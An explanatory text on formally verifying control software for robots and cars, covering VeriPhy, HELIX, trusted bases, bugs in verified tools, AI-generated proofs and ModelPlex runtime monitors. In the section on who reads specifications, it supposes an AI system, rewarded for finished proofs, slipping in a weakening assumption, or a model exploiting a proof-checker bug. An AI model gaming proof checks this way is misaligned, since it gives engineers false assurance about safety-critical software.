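The compilation proof assumes that Python's numbers behave as real numbers, but they are floating-point numbers, which a computer stores to about 16 significant digits. Most decimal fractions cannot be stored exactly in this form, and each operation may round its result.

Suppose a robot may continue only if the distance to an obstacle is more than 0.3 metres. Its software calculates the distance by adding two lengths, 0.1 and 0.2 metres. The exact sum is 0.3, so the robot should stop. But the computer gets 0.30000000000000004 and stores the 0.3 limit as a number slightly below 0.3, so the check passes and the robot continues.

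The proof relied on the comparison giving the right answer, but the comparison gave the wrong one. An error this small will not make a robot crash by itself, but longer calculations can accumulate larger errors, so someone has to work out how large they can get.

*Interval arithmetic* solves this problem by storing two bounds for each quantity, always rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so that the true value must lie between them. In the example, the sum lies between 0.29999999999999993 and 0.30000000000000004, and the threshold lies between 0.29999999999999998 and 0.30000000000000004. The distance is definitely greater than the threshold only if its lower bound exceeds the threshold's upper bound, and definitely not greater only if its upper bound is at or below the threshold's lower bound. Neither condition holds here, so the result is "unknown", and a robot designed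 to be cautious stops.

### VeriPhy: guarding a controller that nobody has verified

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built *VeriPhy*, a more complete route from a proved dL model to machine code. The controller that does the driving does not have to be verified. Instead, VeriPhy generates a *sandbox*, a small program that checks each of the untrusted controller's decisions against the model and replaces any that fail with a safe one. *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) calls this arrangement crucial for combining verified models with practical software, since the controller can be a black box of any complexity.

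Their main example is a robot driving towards an obstacle at distance d. It can set its speed v to anything from 0 to V, and at most ε seconds pass between decisions. If d is at least εV, even the top speed is safe until the next decision; otherwise the robot must stop. In the experiments V was 25 cm/s and ε was 0.22 s, so the threshold was 5.5 cm. On each cycle the sandbox does the following:

1. It asks the untrusted controller for a speed.
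2. It accepts the speed if it is zero, or if d ≥ εV and the speed is between 0 and V. Otherwise it sets the speed to zero.
3. It sends the speed to the motors and reads the sensors again.
4. It checks that the new readings fit the model of the robot's motion, and raises an alarm if they do not.

The safety proof requires only that the remaining distance be at least v(ε − t), so that the robot cannot reach the obstacle before its next decision. If the robot is travelling at 25 cm/s, then 0.1 seconds after a decision it must still have at least 3 cm left. Requiring the new distance to match the exact prediction, d − vt, would set off alarms constantly, because real sensors are never that accurate.

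Bohrer and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that the sandbox is safe for real numbers. They then proved in Isabelle/HOL, another theorem prover, that when the same checks use interval arithmetic on 32-bit integers, any "true" or "false" result is also correct for real numbers. If a computed number is too large for 32 bits, the software replaces it with a marker for infinity. A check can also return "unknown", which the sandbox treats as a failure. This is a legitimate refinement because the proved model allows the robot to stop at any time, so stopping in doubtful cases adds no new behaviour.

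A poor choice of units can make the values in a check too large for 32-bit integers. VeriPhy's formulas contain no division, so an engineer would have to multiply the safe-distance inequality by 2bB to remove the fractions. With lengths in centimetres, the gap of 56.5 metres from the earlier example becomes 2 × 400 × 800 × 5,650, or about 3.6 billion, while the largest signed 32-bit integer is about 2.1 billion. The check could no longer return "true", so the car would brake even though the gap was sufficient, which would make it useless but not unsafe. In decimetres, the same product is about 3.6 million, which fits.

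The final step uses CakeML, a verified compiler for an ML-family language. Its correctness theorem guarantees that the machine code behaves like the source program, except that it may stop if it runs out of memory. Bohrer and colleagues proved that their CakeML program correctly implements the sandbox, so the compiler's theorem extends that result to the machine code. CakeML can also translate functions from the theorem prover HOL4 and prove the translation equivalent to the original. *Dandelion* (2022), a tool that checks approximations of mathematical functions, uses this translation for speed, because a single multiplication of large fractions inside HOL4 could take up to six hours. The compiled version keeps the guarantees of the original, but the code that reads its input is unverified.

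The complete VeriPhy theorem guarantees that the robot is in a safe state as long as the sandbox has raised no alarm and has not run out of memory. It assumes that the sensor readings are correct and that the software drivers for the sensors and motors meet a specification of about 150 lines. It also assumes that the loop eventually stops, since real systems do not run forever. After an alarm about the motion, the robot can still try to stop, but the theorem no longer guarantees that stopping is safe.

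### The robot experiments

Experiments had to show that the sandbox allowed useful driving, because one that always stopped the robot would satisfy the same theorem. Bohrer and colleagues used a GoPiGo3, a small robot based on the Raspberry Pi computer, with a laser distance sensor. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight at it, at set speeds of 10 to 25 cm/s.

With a correct controller, the robot drove up to a stationary obstacle and stopped close to it without triggering the sandbox's control check. A deliberately faulty controller switched to full speed near the obstacle. The sandbox overrode it about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. The sandbox intervened below its 5.5 cm threshold because it checks only once per cycle, which took 180 to 220 milliseconds. The robot also followed the obstacle when it moved away and stopped before reaching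 it when it approached.

The researchers also simulated larger disturbances and obstacles that moved maliciously. The monitor tolerated small sensor disturbances and detected the dangerous ones. Bohrer and colleagues write that the emergency stop then kept the simulated robot safe, but the caption of their graph describes these runs as collisions caused by the environment, so the outcome is unclear. In any case, a robot that can only stop cannot avoid an obstacle that keeps moving towards it.

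These results are good evidence that the checks are fast enough and do not cause constant false alarms, at least on a slow indoor robot. The theorem does not match the robot exactly, because the proof for the CakeML program assumes exact sensor readings and this sensor can be wrong by 3 cm. The experimenters allowed for this error with a safety margin of about the same size. They note that wider intervals could represent the uncertainty inside the proof, but did not use them.

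### HELIX: fast code with floating-point numbers

Whole numbers were enough for the GoPiGo3, but much control software uses floating-point arithmetic and has to run quickly on cheap processors. *HELIX* (Zaliva, Zakowski et al., 2025) presents a system that generates such code, with its proofs in the theorem prover Coq. The system outputs LLVM IR, a low-level language that the LLVM compiler tools translate into machine code for many kinds of chip.

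Their main example is a safety monitor for a robot among moving obstacles. It allows the robot to proceed only if

distance > v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

where v is the robot's speed, b its braking, A its maximum acceleration, V the obstacle's maximum speed and ε the time between checks. The distance is the larger of the separations along the two axes of the map. On the right, v²/(2b) is the robot's braking distance and Vv/b is how far the obstacle can travel during that braking. The last term allows for what both can do before the next check. For a robot at 2 m/s with b = 2, A = 1, V = 1 and ε = 0.1, the required distance is about 2.46 metres.

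HELIX uses an older program, SPIRAL, to find an efficient way to compute the formula. Nobody has verified SPIRAL, but this isn't necessary because HELIX checks each step SPIRAL proposes. It accepts a step only if there is a lemma, proved in Coq, that this kind of rearrangement leaves the result unchanged. This approach, called *translation validation*, checks the output for one particular program instead of proving that the translator works for all programs.

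Every version of the monitor gives exactly the same result, up to and including the one that is an ordinary program with loops and memory but still computes with real numbers. The next version has the same structure but uses 64-bit floating-point numbers, so exact equality is no longer possible. Zaliva and colleagues instead required the floating-point program to return "unsafe" whenever the real-number formula does. The program may sometimes stop the robot unnecessarily, but it must never let the robot continue when the exact formula would not.

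To prove this, they reduced the program to a single comparison between two arithmetic expressions. They then used Gappa, a tool that calculates bounds on rounding errors, with explicit ranges for the inputs, such as speeds up to 20 m/s and positions within 5,000 metres of the origin. The error was at most 2 × 10⁻¹³ on one side of the comparison and 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ on the other. The program therefore counts the distance as sufficient only if it exceeds the required distance by more than the sum of these bounds, 1.11 × 10⁻¹² metres. A margin large enough to keep the robot from ever moving would also have met the one-sided requirement, but this one is far smaller than an atom and makes no practical difference.

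A verified compiler then translates the floating-point program into LLVM IR. Zaliva and colleagues compare their method with that of CompCert, a verified compiler for C. CompCert's theorem is a form of refinement, in which every observable behaviour of the compiled program must be a behaviour of the source. Its proof shows that the program's steps after each transformation match those before it, then combines these results. The theorem also covers runs that never end, so a source program that runs forever must compile to code that runs forever. This makes it stronger than the Python theorem, which compares final states. HELIX reaches an equivalent kind of result by a different technique, for programs that run without errors.

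The final theorem covers only this monitor. The LLVM IR code meets the one-sided requirement if its inputs are within the stated ranges and another program has calculated the constants in a prescribed way. For another application, someone would have to redo the error analysis and connect the pieces by hand. The development is about 80,000 lines of Coq, and the monitor is 368 lines of LLVM IR.

The proof does not cover the machine code. No verified compiler from LLVM IR to machine code existed for HELIX to use, so the ordinary LLVM tools must do that step. The formula's safety depends on a separate proof in KeYmaera X, which Coq does not check. The theorem also does not cover the code that reads the sensors, calls the monitor and applies the brakes.

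### What each route proves

| Step | Strauss and Mitsch, Python | Bohrer and colleagues, VeriPhy | Zaliva and colleagues, HELIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model or formula is safe | Proved in KeYmaera X | Proved in KeYmaera X | Taken from a proof in KeYmaera X |
| The program stays within it | Proved by hand for one free-driving controller | Proved for the sandbox; the controller can be arbitrary | Proved in Coq for the monitor |
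| Machine numbers give safe answers | Assumed | Proved, with 32-bit intervals | Proved for this monitor and its input ranges |
| Translation into a programming language | Proved by hand, to Python | Proved, to CakeML | Proved, to LLVM IR |
| Translation into machine code | Assumed | Proved | Assumed |
| Sensors and motors work as described | Not applicable; both cars are simulated | Assumed; monitors detect some failures | Assumed |

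VeriPhy has the fewest gaps, and its sandbox suits software that is too complicated to verify. HELIX is the better fit where a monitor needs fast floating-point code, if its users are willing to trust the LLVM compiler. The Python route is the easiest to follow and is adequate for its main purpose, finding errors in a model by simulation, but it would not be enough for software that controls a car's brakes.

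## What does a proof about code still take on trust?

VeriPhy's proof ends at machine code. Machine code is still a mathematical object, a list of numbers whose meaning comes from a written description of a processor. The proof doesn't cover what a chip does with those numbers, which is a question of physics. The philosopher James Fetzer used this gap to attack the whole field in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988).

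Fetzer distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures that people can prove theorems about, from running programs, whose physical effects depend on the chip, the memory and the power supply. A proof about an abstract machine applies to a physical one only if we assume that the two behave alike. Observation can support that assumption but never make it certain. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

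Ten computer scientists, including Leveson, wrote to the journal that the article was "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and that it misrepresented the purpose of verification. The logician Jon Barwise responded more calmly in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), which treated the gap as common to all applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also reasons about a model of steel. Others moved the gap closer to the physical hardware by proving more of the system. In *An Approach to Systems Verification* (1989), Bevier, Hunt, Moore and Young linked proofs from a small programming language, through an assembler, to the logic gates of a microprocessor design.

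Fetzer is right that some premise about the physical world remains, however many layers of the system are proved correct. But his argument applies equally to a well-tested chip and to one with a known fault, so it does not help an engineer decide which proofs to rely on. To decide, the engineer needs to know what each proof assumes and what evidence supports each assumption.

### The trusted base

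A proof's *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the proof to apply but is not itself proved. It has four main parts.

We must first trust the specification, because a proof of the wrong property is worthless even if everything else is correct. For the following car, the specification is the formula x₁ ≤ x₂ together with the starting condition A.

A proof about code also depends on the accuracy of its models of whatever the code runs on. VeriPhy needed models of the robot's motion, the processor's instructions, and the sensor and motor drivers. Such models can be quite specific. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about an ordinary Linux program on the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers. The proof assumes that the processor matches the one in the developers' test machine, that the operating system grants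 every request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The program may still get stuck or crash in its startup code, because the proof shows only that runs that get past that point end as specified.

The third part is the proof checker. Most theorem provers have a large, complex part that searches for proofs and a small *kernel* that accepts a step only if it follows one of the logic's rules. An error in the kernel can let a false theorem through, unlike an error in the search, which just wastes time. VeriPhy's proofs come from several provers, so its users must trust more than one kernel.

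Finally, the proof's guarantee depends on the unproved code around the proved part, such as the code that reads a sensor, saves a file or allocates memory. This surrounding code can pass the proved code an input that the theorem excludes, or mishandle a correct output.

A mistake in the trusted base can do more damage than a mistake in a test. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that anyone can check a reported bug, whereas one error in a definition can undermine a whole proof with no visible sign.

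### What testers found in verified software

The classic evidence of compiler bugs dates from 2011. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr) described Csmith, a program that writes random but valid C programs, each of which prints a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If they differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

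CompCert, the verified C compiler, mishandled a function that returned the result of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the function should always return 1 (true). CompCert compared the two sides as unsigned numbers, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295, and returned 0. This bug and five like it were in CompCert's front end, which reads the C text and had no proof at the time.

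Another fault was in CompCert's model of the hardware. A PowerPC instruction stores a certain memory offset in 16 bits, so the offset can't be lower than −32,768. The model left out this limit, and the compiler produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432. The assembler, which runs next, rejected the instruction, so the mistake did no harm.

CompCert's developers then extended the proof to cover much of the faulty front end. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing the new version and found no wrong code, though they found some from every other compiler they tested. This is strong evidence that the proof ruled out the errors it was meant to rule out. The results also show the value of testing a verified program, since the earlier tests had exposed faults in code the proof did not yet cover.

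Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy used code review and testing to look for bugs in three verified distributed systems, programs that run on several computers and must keep their data consistent. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), they reported 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers while others returned wrong results to users. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the layer of ordinary code that connected the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools.

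One of the proofs, for example, assumed that the network would never deliver the same message twice. The code used a network protocol that can deliver duplicates, and a duplicate could make the stored data inconsistent. As with the car on the wet road, the theorem's "if" part was false. In another system, the server deleted its old saved copy of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost everything. Fonseca and colleagues then built a toolkit that tests these boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

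Both studies describe software as it was a decade or more ago, but testers still find faults in the same places. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a version of the compression library zlib that had been verified in the theorem prover Lean. The testing used fuzzing, which runs a program on many random inputs, and found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its block of memory. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the ordinary code that every compiled Lean program depends on, so the theorem about zlib did not cover it.

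In a robot like VeriPhy's, the corresponding code converts laser readings into distances and converts speeds into motor commands. These studies suggest that testers with limited time should check that code before looking for errors in the sandbox.

### Testing the tools that do the proving

Many engineers who design control software never use a theorem prover. They draw block diagrams in Simulink, a commercial program in which each block adds, multiplies, delays or switches signals, and they can simulate the diagrams directly. A *model checker* automatically checks whether every run of such a diagram satisfies a property. Simulink's maker, MathWorks, sells one called Simulink Design Verifier (SLDV). A wrong answer from SLDV can mislead an engineer just as a faulty kernel in a theorem prover can.

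The exact meaning of a Simulink diagram can be hard to determine. Suppose a block uses 8-bit integers to divide 1 by 3 and multiply the result by 12. Rounding down after each operation gives 0, but Simulink gives 4. The documentation leaves many such cases unclear, so a model checker can analyse a slightly different diagram from the one the simulator runs.

In *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers*, Ishii, Tomita and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They generated 2,168 small diagrams covering ten types of block. Most were a single block with particular settings and inputs. For each diagram, they ran the simulator, recorded its output to the last bit, and had the model checker try to prove that the diagram produces this output. They then loosened the test by replacing some of the exact inputs and outputs with inequalities, and compared SLDV's verdicts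 with those of their own checker.

| Result for SLDV | 2020 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the simulator's exact output | 94% | 96% |
| Agreed with the other checker on the loosened tests | 80% | 90% |
| Ran out of time on the loosened tests | 178 | 104 |
| Called a property valid although a run violated it | 57 | 101 |

Most of the failures in the first row are harmless. The result was too large for the number format, the simulator recorded it as infinity, and SLDV reported that it does not support infinite numbers. On the loosened tests, the same limitation was dangerous because SLDV ignored the runs that reached infinity and declared the property valid. The newer version gave more of these wrong answers, partly because it reached a verdict in cases the older one had left undecided.

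Infinite values do occur in driving software. A program that divides the gap to the car ahead by the closing speed, to estimate the time to a collision, gets infinity whenever the two cars travel at the same speed. (In some of the tests that involved dividing by zero, SLDV answered "undecided", which at least warns the user.)

Ishii and colleagues' own checker passed every test of the first kind, but only because they kept correcting it until it did. They chose the tests to cover pairs of settings, with only a few input values for each type of number, so the pass rates do not predict how often SLDV gives a wrong result for a real design.

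### Certificates that a small program can check

An engineer can require a complicated tool to supply evidence for each answer instead of testing the tool itself. Programs that solve large logic puzzles already produce a proof along with the answer, and a much simpler verified program checks the proof. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) applies this approach to equations of motion.

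A reachability tool takes a set of starting states and calculates a region that should contain every state the system can reach within a given time. If the region contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for that time. These tools divide the time into small steps, use rounded arithmetic and apply many tricks to keep the region narrow, so errors can enter in many places.

One of Qian and Platzer's examples is small enough to follow by hand. A quantity x starts at some value z between 1 and 1.25 and grows at the rate x² for an eighth of a second. An untrusted tool proposes that x is z + z²t at time t, give or take 0.125. The checker assumes that the error stays within this margin and puts the proposal into the equation of motion, which gives bounds on how fast x can grow. It then adds up that growth over time and works out how far x can have strayed from the formula. The answer is between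 −0.047 and 0.082. That range lies strictly inside the assumed margin, and a theorem about such calculations then guarantees that the true motion does too. (Starting from 1.25, the exact value at the end is 1.481 and the formula gives 1.445.)

The source of the proposal doesn't matter. Qian and Platzer proved that whenever a proposal passes this kind of check with some margin, dL's existing rules are enough to prove it correct. They extended the result to the long chains of steps that real tools produce.

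Qian and Platzer then extracted 17 certificates from three established tools, using problems from an annual competition. A checker written in Lean accepted all eight certificates from the tool Ariadne and rejected all nine from the other two, Flow\* and JuliaReach. In eight of the nine rejected certificates, the first step failed. A calculated region may still be correct for some other reason when its certificate is rejected. But the rejections led Qian and Platzer to implementation errors in two tools, and they used these errors to construct other problems on which the calculated region was wrong.

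A version of the checker inside KeYmaera X, which relies only on that prover's small kernel, needed about eight minutes for ten steps of the easiest problems and could not finish a single step of most of the others. The Lean version checked 134,888 steps in about half an hour because it runs as compiled code, without rebuilding the full proof for Lean's kernel to inspect. Its users must therefore also trust Lean's compiler and runtime, and the zlib tester found the buffer overflow in that runtime. The certificates also cover only equations made of additions and multiplications, so a model of a steered car with sines and tangents would first have to be rewritten.

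### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs about code were long too expensive for all but a few showpiece projects. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) attributes the recent surge of interest in them mainly to AI, which makes proofs cheaper and also produces programs that nobody fully understands. The theorem prover seems to remove the need to trust the AI. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that it does not matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

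The largest demonstration so far came in October 2026 from the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the language model Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The project used fuzz tests that the libraries already had in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually tests open-source software, instead of asking people to write 123 specifications. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a file of random bytes to one part of a library, such as an image decoder. Its unwritten requirement is that no file should make the program crash. The project stated this requirement as a theorem about the test program after compilation for RISC-V, a family of processors with a comparatively simple instruction set. The theorem is that for every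 input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, the theorem prover formerly called Coq, checked them. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not have tested them all.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) counts 239 such theorems and reports that the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Attempts to prove the theorems also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that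 reads XML files. Claude patched such bugs, so some of the theorems are about a corrected library rather than the version already installed on people's computers.

The guarantee has other limits. It covers only the parts of each library that the fuzz tests call. The model has one thread of execution, a fixed amount of memory and an idealised Linux, and it leaves out hardware faults and libraries loaded at run time. According to Leip, Anthropic points out that most people use these libraries on other processors and with a different standard C library. For example, the standard routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on the x86 machine that Leip's team studied, compared with 14 instructions and four jumps in the simpler library compiled for RISC-V.

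"The program does not crash" is also a weak requirement. An image decoder that returned a black square for every file would meet it, and so would a braking controller that never braked. For the version of zlib in the Linux kernel, the project proved the stronger property that the code follows the published standard for its format.

The project also proved that an interpreter for part of the Python language agrees with a formal account of how Python behaves. It then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET reports that the mismatches, which would number about 850, were known edge cases. The proof could not have supplied this evidence that the new interpreter behaves like the standard one, because it takes the formal account of Python as given.

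### Who reads the specification?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that nobody would read proofs about programs. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read it, teach it and build on it, and that no one would do this for thousands of tedious lines. They were right that people wouldn't read these proofs, but a kernel can now check 180 million lines without a human reader. This check cannot establish whether the theorem is useful.

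People used to make that judgement. When researchers called CompCert a verified compiler, Keles writes, others could assume the theorem was not trivial, because experts had reviewed it and had built other systems on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, and reviewers cannot keep up. He wants people to stop using the phrase and instead state which property was proved and what was taken on trust.

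*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes what goes wrong when an AI writes the model and the specification as well as the proof, and nobody reviews them. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the evidence they cite comes mostly from other groups. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used distributed database. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of Etcd's algorithm, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with the actual code. Across the leading AI models in that benchmark, the formal models were almost always grammatical but scored only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

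Specifications can also be wrong without producing an error. Another benchmark included the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). An AI system translated it into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never true and the Lean version can be proved even though the original statement is false. In a further study, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics.

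The same thing could happen with the safe following distance. A prover will reject the misprinted formula in Strauss and Mitsch's article, which has ½a in place of ½aρ², because it is unsafe for long reaction times. But if someone adds the assumption ρ ≤ 1 to A, the misprinted distance is never shorter than the correct one, and the theorem becomes provable. An AI system rewarded for completing proofs might well add that assumption. The kernel would accept the proof, and a car with a two-second reaction time would be using a formula proved only for reaction times of up to one second. Someone has to read A to catch the problem, though it would take only a minute.

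The kernel may also accept some invalid proofs. Keles notes that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider whether a language model has exploited a bug in the kernel, and that a separate tool for validating such proofs is becoming standard. The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* similarly criticizes the assumption that anything formal must be good work. Kernels have mostly been used by honest people who made mistakes, and a system that tries millions of variations until one is accepted tests them more severely.

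Leip is more optimistic, arguing that the part people must review is small and can shrink further. Proving properties of the binary, the file of instructions that the processor runs, removes the need to trust the compiler or to model each programming language. Many proofs can share the same checker and processor model, so people need to do the work on those only once. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code library behind the messaging app Signal, at the level of machine code. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which a small team can read.

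Keles accepts that binaries are the better target but still calls the trusted base huge, because it includes a full description of the processor and of how Linux treats a program. Those descriptions contain the assumptions about I/O, memory and timing. Leip has the better case here, because engineers can test a shared processor model against real chips, and everyone who uses the model benefits from the corrections. Control software would benefit from proofs about binaries. HELIX's safety monitor still depends on unverified LLVM tools for its last step, and a proof about the finished binary would remove that dependence.

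Moving to binaries, however, doesn't show that the specification is right, so the worry that Keles shares with Tolmach and Klaus remains. Theorem's *lf-lean* proposes that people review one generator of specifications and then apply it to any number of programs. The fuzz tests worked this way because "does not crash" means the same thing for an image decoder as for an XML reader. A specification for following distance, by contrast, contains braking limits, reaction times and a decision about what counts as a collision, and someone who knows the vehicle has to check these for each design.

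## How is an existing implementation checked against a verified model?

The VeriPhy sandbox and the HELIX monitor were derived from formulas already proved safe. But programmers wrote most driving software over many years in ordinary programming languages, and nobody is going to derive it from a proof. To use a verified model with such software, an engineer has to record what the software and the vehicle do and check whether the model allows it.

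*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) made this comparison exact. It turns a dL model into a monitor, a formula that a computer can check many times a second, and proves that the monitor is correct. VeriPhy uses the same method to produce its checks.

### Choosing what to check

For the following car, checking the requirement x₁ ≤ x₂ detects a violation only after the cars have collided. The loop invariant fails earlier, but still too late, because the proof shows the controller to be safe only from states in which the invariant is true. A car cannot undo a step when a check fails, as ordinary software often can.

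ModelPlex instead compares successive readings. Let x stand for the values of all the variables at one reading and x⁺ for their values at the next. The monitor has to establish whether the model has a run from one to the other, which in dL is

⟨α*⟩ (x = x⁺)

where α* is the whole model, loop included. If this is true of every successive pair, the short runs join up into one long run of the model. The safety proof covers every run that starts where A is true, so it covers this one, and the car was safe at the latest reading. The argument needs both forms of dL formula: the [ ] form for the safety proof and the ⟨ ⟩ form for the monitor.

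A car cannot evaluate that formula while driving because it contains a loop, an unlimited choice of accelerations and a differential equation. ModelPlex therefore reduces it to plain arithmetic beforehand.

### From a model to a line of arithmetic

Mitsch and Platzer show the reduction on a water tank that must never overflow. The tank holds x litres and has room for m. The model is a loop. In each pass, the controller picks a flow f, negative for draining, that is at least −1 litre per second and too small to overfill the tank within ε seconds. It then restarts a clock t, and the water rises or falls at the rate f until the controller runs again, at most ε seconds later. With x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ for the values at the later reading, each part of the model leaves something behind:

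| Part of the model | What the monitor checks |
|---|---|
| The loop | A single pass, which is stricter than necessary but enough |
| `f := *` | Nothing by itself; the only flow worth trying is the measured one, f⁺ |
| The test of whether f is within its limits | −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε |
| `x′ = f` | x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, from the solution of the equation |
| `x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε` | x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε |

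The equation's limits must hold throughout the motion, but the level changes at a constant rate, so checking both ends is enough.

Suppose the tank has a capacity of 10 litres and holds 9, and ε is 2 seconds. The flow may then be at most 0.5 litres per second. A controller that chooses 0.8 fails the check at once, even though the tank would still have room a second later. If the flow is 0.5 but the level after one second is 9.8 litres, a different check fails, because the equation gives 9.5. This failure means that something in the physical tank or its sensor does not match the model.

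This formula is easy to get wrong when written by hand. For example, someone might turn the instruction that restarts the clock, `t := 0`, into a check that t⁺ = 0, although the clock has been running by the time of the later reading. KeYmaera X avoids such mistakes by deriving the monitor with the rules of dL. It tries to prove the ⟨ ⟩ formula before the values of x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ are known, and the conditions on those values that it cannot yet prove become the monitor. If the later readings satisfy these conditions, the proof is complete for that one run.

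Doing this work in advance matters because deciding a formula for all real numbers can take extremely long, while evaluating it for particular numbers takes time proportional to its length.

### The monitor for the following rule

Strauss and Mitsch derived a monitor for the control decisions in their RSS model. Leaving out the conditions that the clock starts at zero and that neither car rolls backwards, it is

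```
( x₂ − x₁ ≥ D  and  −B ≤ u₁⁺ ≤ a  and  −B ≤ u₂⁺ ≤ a )
or
( x₂ − x₁ ≤ D  and  ( u₁⁺ ≤ −b  or  (v₁ = 0 and u₁⁺ = 0) )
               and  ( u₂⁺ ≥ −B  or  (v₂ = 0 and u₂⁺ = 0) ) )
```

The last line in the article has B where it should have −B, the same error as in the article's model. A programmer who copied that line would get an alarm whenever the gap was short and the lead car was moving, unless the lead car was accelerating at 8 m/s² or more.

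With both cars at 20 m/s and the constants used earlier, D is 56.5 metres. At a gap of 60 metres, the rear car may have any acceleration from −8 to 2 m/s². At 50 metres, it must brake at 4 m/s² or harder, and a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² satisfies neither half of the formula.

Strauss and Mitsch tested the monitor in simulation on a deliberately faulty controller, which kept accelerating for one more step when it should have begun to brake. The monitor raised an alarm at that step. When the simulation let the controller continue, the rear car hit the lead car. Braking at the alarm would have prevented the collision. The alarm also showed which condition had failed, so a programmer would know where to look.

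A monitor can also expose a fault in a model that nobody has proved safe yet. If a simulated collision happens without an earlier alarm, the model allows every step that led to it.

The formula includes u₂, the lead car's acceleration, which is available in a simulator but not in a real rear car. On a road, the software could check u₁ before acting on it, but could check u₂ only afterwards, from the change in the lead car's measured speed.

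### Checking commands and checking consequences

A *controller monitor* checks a command before it reaches the brakes, so the software can discard a command that fails. A *plant monitor*, which Mitsch and Platzer call a model monitor, compares readings taken before and after the car has moved to check whether the physical world behaved as the equations predict.

The earlier wet-road example shows why a car needs both monitors. The rear car reaches 22 m/s and then, as required, commands its brakes to slow it at 4 m/s². The controller monitor accepts this command. But the tyres can deliver only 3 m/s², so a second later the car is travelling at 19 m/s instead of 18, and the plant monitor raises an alarm.

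A plant monitor derived from a valid proof can still raise alarms constantly. Every real ball violates the monitor Platzer derived from the bouncing-ball proof, because real balls lose some speed at each bounce. He adds that renaming the ball's proof file to car.kyx would not make any car safer. The monitor would reveal the substitution immediately, which the proof could not. Mitsch and Platzer write that frequent alarms are a sign that the model needs revising.

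On the wet road, though, the alarm comes too late to prevent a collision with the lead car, because the car is already braking as hard as its tyres allow. ModelPlex also has a *prediction monitor*, which checks before a command goes out whether a disturbance of limited size could break the invariant by the next cycle, and hands over to a safer controller if so. Because it checks only one cycle ahead, it can allow for a brief slip, but not for tyres that grip badly all the way to a standstill. To cover that case, the engineer has to put the weaker braking into the model itself, and the car must again keep a gap of 76.7 metres.

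### What has to be true for a fallback to work

An alarm is useful only if the system then does something safe. Usually, a simple program called a *fallback controller* takes over when a monitor's check fails. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) gives the conditions this controller must satisfy.

Their definition is that every action of the fallback must be one that the verified model's controller could have chosen in the same state. For the following car, braking somewhere between b and B qualifies. The model permits it whether the gap is long or short, and a car that has stopped sets its acceleration to zero. (The theorem concerns only the car in front. Somebody else has to consider the lorry behind.)

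When a controller monitor rejects a command, the fallback substitutes a permitted action. Because the invariant was true before the decision, the safety proof shows that it is still true after the next stretch of motion. This guarantee requires the substitution to happen before the rejected command reaches the brakes, and the car to move as the model predicts until the next decision.

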